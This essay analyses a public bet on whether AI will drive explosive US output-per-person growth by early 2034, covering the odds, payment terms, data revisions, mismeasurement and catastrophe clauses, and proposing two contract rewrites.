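Growth of 20 per cent is far above the median forecasts in a recent survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and the median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent a year. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected only about 4 per cent. Gad Levanon expects 3 to 4 per cent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, EconoTimes reports. Musk endorsed the post about doublings,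 but in September he guessed that growth in 2027 would be above 3.3 per cent (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year*, 2026).

But these are central forecasts, and the bet is about an extreme outcome. A person can expect 2.5 per cent growth and still give explosive growth a one in ten chance. Given the surveys, 20 per cent looks generous to Moll's side, but they can't show that it is wrong.

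Moll's own argument is that explosive growth is possible in standard economic theory but needs five things to be true together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

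If the five were independent, each would need a probability of about 72 per cent for their joint probability to reach 20 per cent. They aren't independent, since an AI that can automate research can probably automate much else, and that helps MacAskill's side. But the second and third depend on what people want to buy and who has money, and better AI doesn't guarantee either.

The bet at least tests the right disagreement, which output per person might settle. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) adds that the two camps stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different general beliefs about the world.

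Commentators have paid more attention to the size of the bet than to the odds. Marginal Revolution called the bet high-stakes and sided with Moll. Anyone who sides with Moll at these odds should put the chance of explosive growth below 20 per cent, but needn't think it absurd. Moll and Imas cite the bet as proof that they have put money on their view, but Imas isn't a party to it and Moll's share is $40,000.

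### Inflation and the form of payment

The parties adjust every payment for consumer price inflation from August 2026 to the settlement date. If prices rise 3 per cent a year until early 2034, a $100,000 debt becomes about $124,500. This protects the winner's buying power but gives them no share in the boom.

Stakes in an index fund would, and Barnett used them for that reason, but they would also change the odds. Suppose US shares double in real terms if growth explodes, but otherwise return 5 per cent a year. MacAskill's $10,000 in shares would be worth about $14,300 in early 2034, and Moll's $40,000 would be worth $80,000 if he lost. The break-even probability would fall from 20 to about 15 per cent. To restore it, Moll would have to stake only about $28,700 in shares. At the original stakes, Ho would owe $400,000 in today's money, so he would gain twice as much by not paying. The parties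 were right to prefer the inflation clause, because it is simpler and *r* is probably not far below 1 for most winners.

Everyone except MacAskill gets cash if they win. If MacAskill wins, Moll "will direct $40,000 to a charity he chooses" that works on AI safety or existential risk. The terms give four examples, including METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a fund run by Giving What We Can. It isn't clear whether "he" is Moll or MacAskill. The examples make this less of a problem, but the two could easily disagree about which AI safety group deserves the money, and replacing the pronoun with a name would be an easy fix.

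The charity clause also makes the value of winning depend on timing. A grant for AI safety may be very useful in the first year of explosive growth, when governments and donors are paying attention, or it may come too late to help. If MacAskill thinks these are equally likely, and that a timely grant does as much good as it would in an ordinary year, his *r* is 0.5 and he needs to be 33 per cent sure that the trigger will be met. Albanie and Cohen, who take cash, don't face this problem unless they plan to give the money away.

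### An honour debt of $200,000

The parties chose not to use escrow. This lets them keep their money invested while they wait, but the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

There is no realistic chance of a lawsuit, so by the earlier condition for default, Ho pays only if he values his reputation and conscience more than the $200,000 he would owe in total. Moll would owe $40,000, and he would find it harder to default unnoticed because he has posted the terms on his website and written about the bet under his own name.

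Suppose Albanie thinks the trigger is 25 per cent likely and a dollar will be worth the same to him whether or not it happens. He breaks even only if Ho is 75 per cent likely to pay. If his *r* were 0.5, he wouldn't break even if Ho were certain to pay.

The bet has a natural protection that many others lack, because the larger debts fall due only when the US economy is booming. A loser who owns shares or a business will probably be richer by then, though one whose income AI had wiped out would be an exception. If growth never explodes, the losers owe only $60,000 in total.

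### Revisions and missing figures

The BEA normally publishes three estimates for each quarter and often revises them again later. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows growth of more than 15.5 per cent over the previous peak. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties wait for the third estimate. Once the bet is settled, later revisions don't change the result.

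A recent revision suggests that the band is wide enough for normal times. On 30 September 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported, the growth figure for the second quarter rose from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. These are annual rates, so the revision raised the estimate of the quarter's output by about 0.17 per cent. If growth over the peak were near the threshold, a revision of that size would move it by about 0.2 percentage points, well within the band, which extends half a point on either side. But revisions could be much larger in an economy that was changing radically, because early estimates rely partly on past patterns.

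The rule also slightly favours MacAskill's side, because a mistaken figure of 16 per cent ends the bet, while a mistaken figure of 14 per cent usually leaves it open for the next release. The BEA will publish several estimates for each of the roughly thirty quarters before the deadline, and any of them could be too high. Always waiting for the third estimate would remove most of this advantage but delay payment by about two months.

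If the BEA abandons the series or the parties dispute the result, the two sides will choose a neutral arbiter only then, when each will know which candidate is likely to favour it. It is also unclear whether the arbiter could rule on the amount owed, which depends on the consumer price index.

Under MacAskill's clause on population, the parties agreed to count only humans. The BEA calculates output per person by dividing output by the number of people, so if it ever counted as many AI systems as there are Americans, measured output per person would halve.

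### Growth that the statistics miss

AI could make people much better off without raising measured output by 15 per cent. Moll and Imas acknowledge this, and it favours Moll.

The difficulty is how statisticians add up goods whose prices are collapsing. Suppose people spend 2 per cent of their money on legal advice. In one year, AI cuts its price by 99 per cent, people use ten times as much of it, and nothing else changes. At the old prices, the extra advice is worth 18 per cent of total output, enough to win the bet. At the new prices, it is worth less than 0.2 per cent. The BEA's method averages growth at old and new prices and keeps updating the prices. If the change were spread evenly over four quarters, the method would show growth of about 2 per cent.

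None of these numbers is a mistake, because a tenfold increase in legal advice may be worth a great deal to a tenant facing eviction but very little to someone who now asks a chatbot about every parking ticket.

A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, raised a similar worry about Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, which doesn't depend on official figures. The reply was that falling prices wouldn't by themselves stop Karnofsky from winning, so long as people wanted the extra goods. Such a rule would help MacAskill's side, but somebody would have to estimate the true growth rate, with $240,000 depending on the answer. The official figure is the better choice for a bet of this size, but it will miss some of what AI does, so the fast-growth side should have asked for longer odds.

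### Death and catastrophe

The terms don't say what happens if a party dies. If each of the five has a 0.2 per cent risk of dying each year, the chance that at least one will die before early 2034 is about 7 per cent. If Ho died, Albanie and Cohen would have to ask his heirs to honour a promise that he made on X and never meant to be enforceable.

They don't mention catastrophe either. If humanity goes extinct, nobody pays or collects. This slightly helps the side betting on growth, which would otherwise have lost in some of those futures. If Albanie puts the chance of extinction before settlement at 10 per cent, his break-even probability for explosive growth falls from 20 to 18 per cent.

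A disaster that people survive is more awkward for the bet. If an AI-driven cyberattack wrecked the economy in 2031, people who had expected AI to change the world would owe $60,000 to people who had doubted it, probably in the middle of a depression. Karnofsky's bet with Caplan avoids this because Karnofsky wins if output either soars or collapses.

Because the bet counts output per person, even a pandemic could win it for MacAskill's side. If one killed a fifth of Americans and total output fell by only 5 per cent, output per survivor would be 0.95/0.8 of the previous peak, or about 19 per cent above it. This isn't likely, because output would probably fall much further at first. But the bet involves people who worry about engineered pandemics, so its terms shouldn't count the effect of one as explosive growth.

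### Two clauses rewritten

The clause on honour and the clause on disputes are the weakest. The first leaves five-sixths of the fast-growth side's possible winnings dependent on one man's goodwill. It could read:

> The parties intend this agreement to be legally binding on them and their estates. Until the bet settles, Ho will keep index-fund shares worth at least $100,000 in August 2026 dollars with an independent custodian, half as security for Albanie and half for Cohen. Ho keeps the dividends and may withdraw anything above that amount.

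If Albanie thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ho will pay whatever isn't secured, the $50,000 in collateral raises the share of the debt Albanie can expect to recover from 50 to 75 per cent. That is exactly what he needs if he thinks the trigger has a 25 per cent chance of being met. Shares are suitable collateral because Ho would owe the money only after a boom. He would keep their returns but couldn't use the shares to buy a house or get through a bad year. If the custodian charged 0.5 per cent a year, the fees would total about $3,700 by early 2034. All five would also need legal advice, since a court in a state like New York might refuse to enforce the agreement.

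The second rewrite names a judge and adds rules for disasters:

> [Name] will decide any dispute about the result or the amount owed. If [Name] cannot, [second name] will. A quarter counts as fast growth only if total real output is also at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. If total real output is more than 20 per cent below its previous peak when a payment falls due, the loser may delay payment until output is back within 20 per cent of that peak, but for no longer than five years.

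Naming judges takes a few emails and perhaps a fee. The right to wait would mostly cost Moll and Ho. At a real return of 5 per cent, receiving $60,000 five years late is equivalent to losing about $13,000, but if they put the chance of such a slump at 3 per cent, the average cost is only $390. The test of total output does not disadvantage MacAskill's side as long as the US population is growing, because total output then rises faster than output per person.
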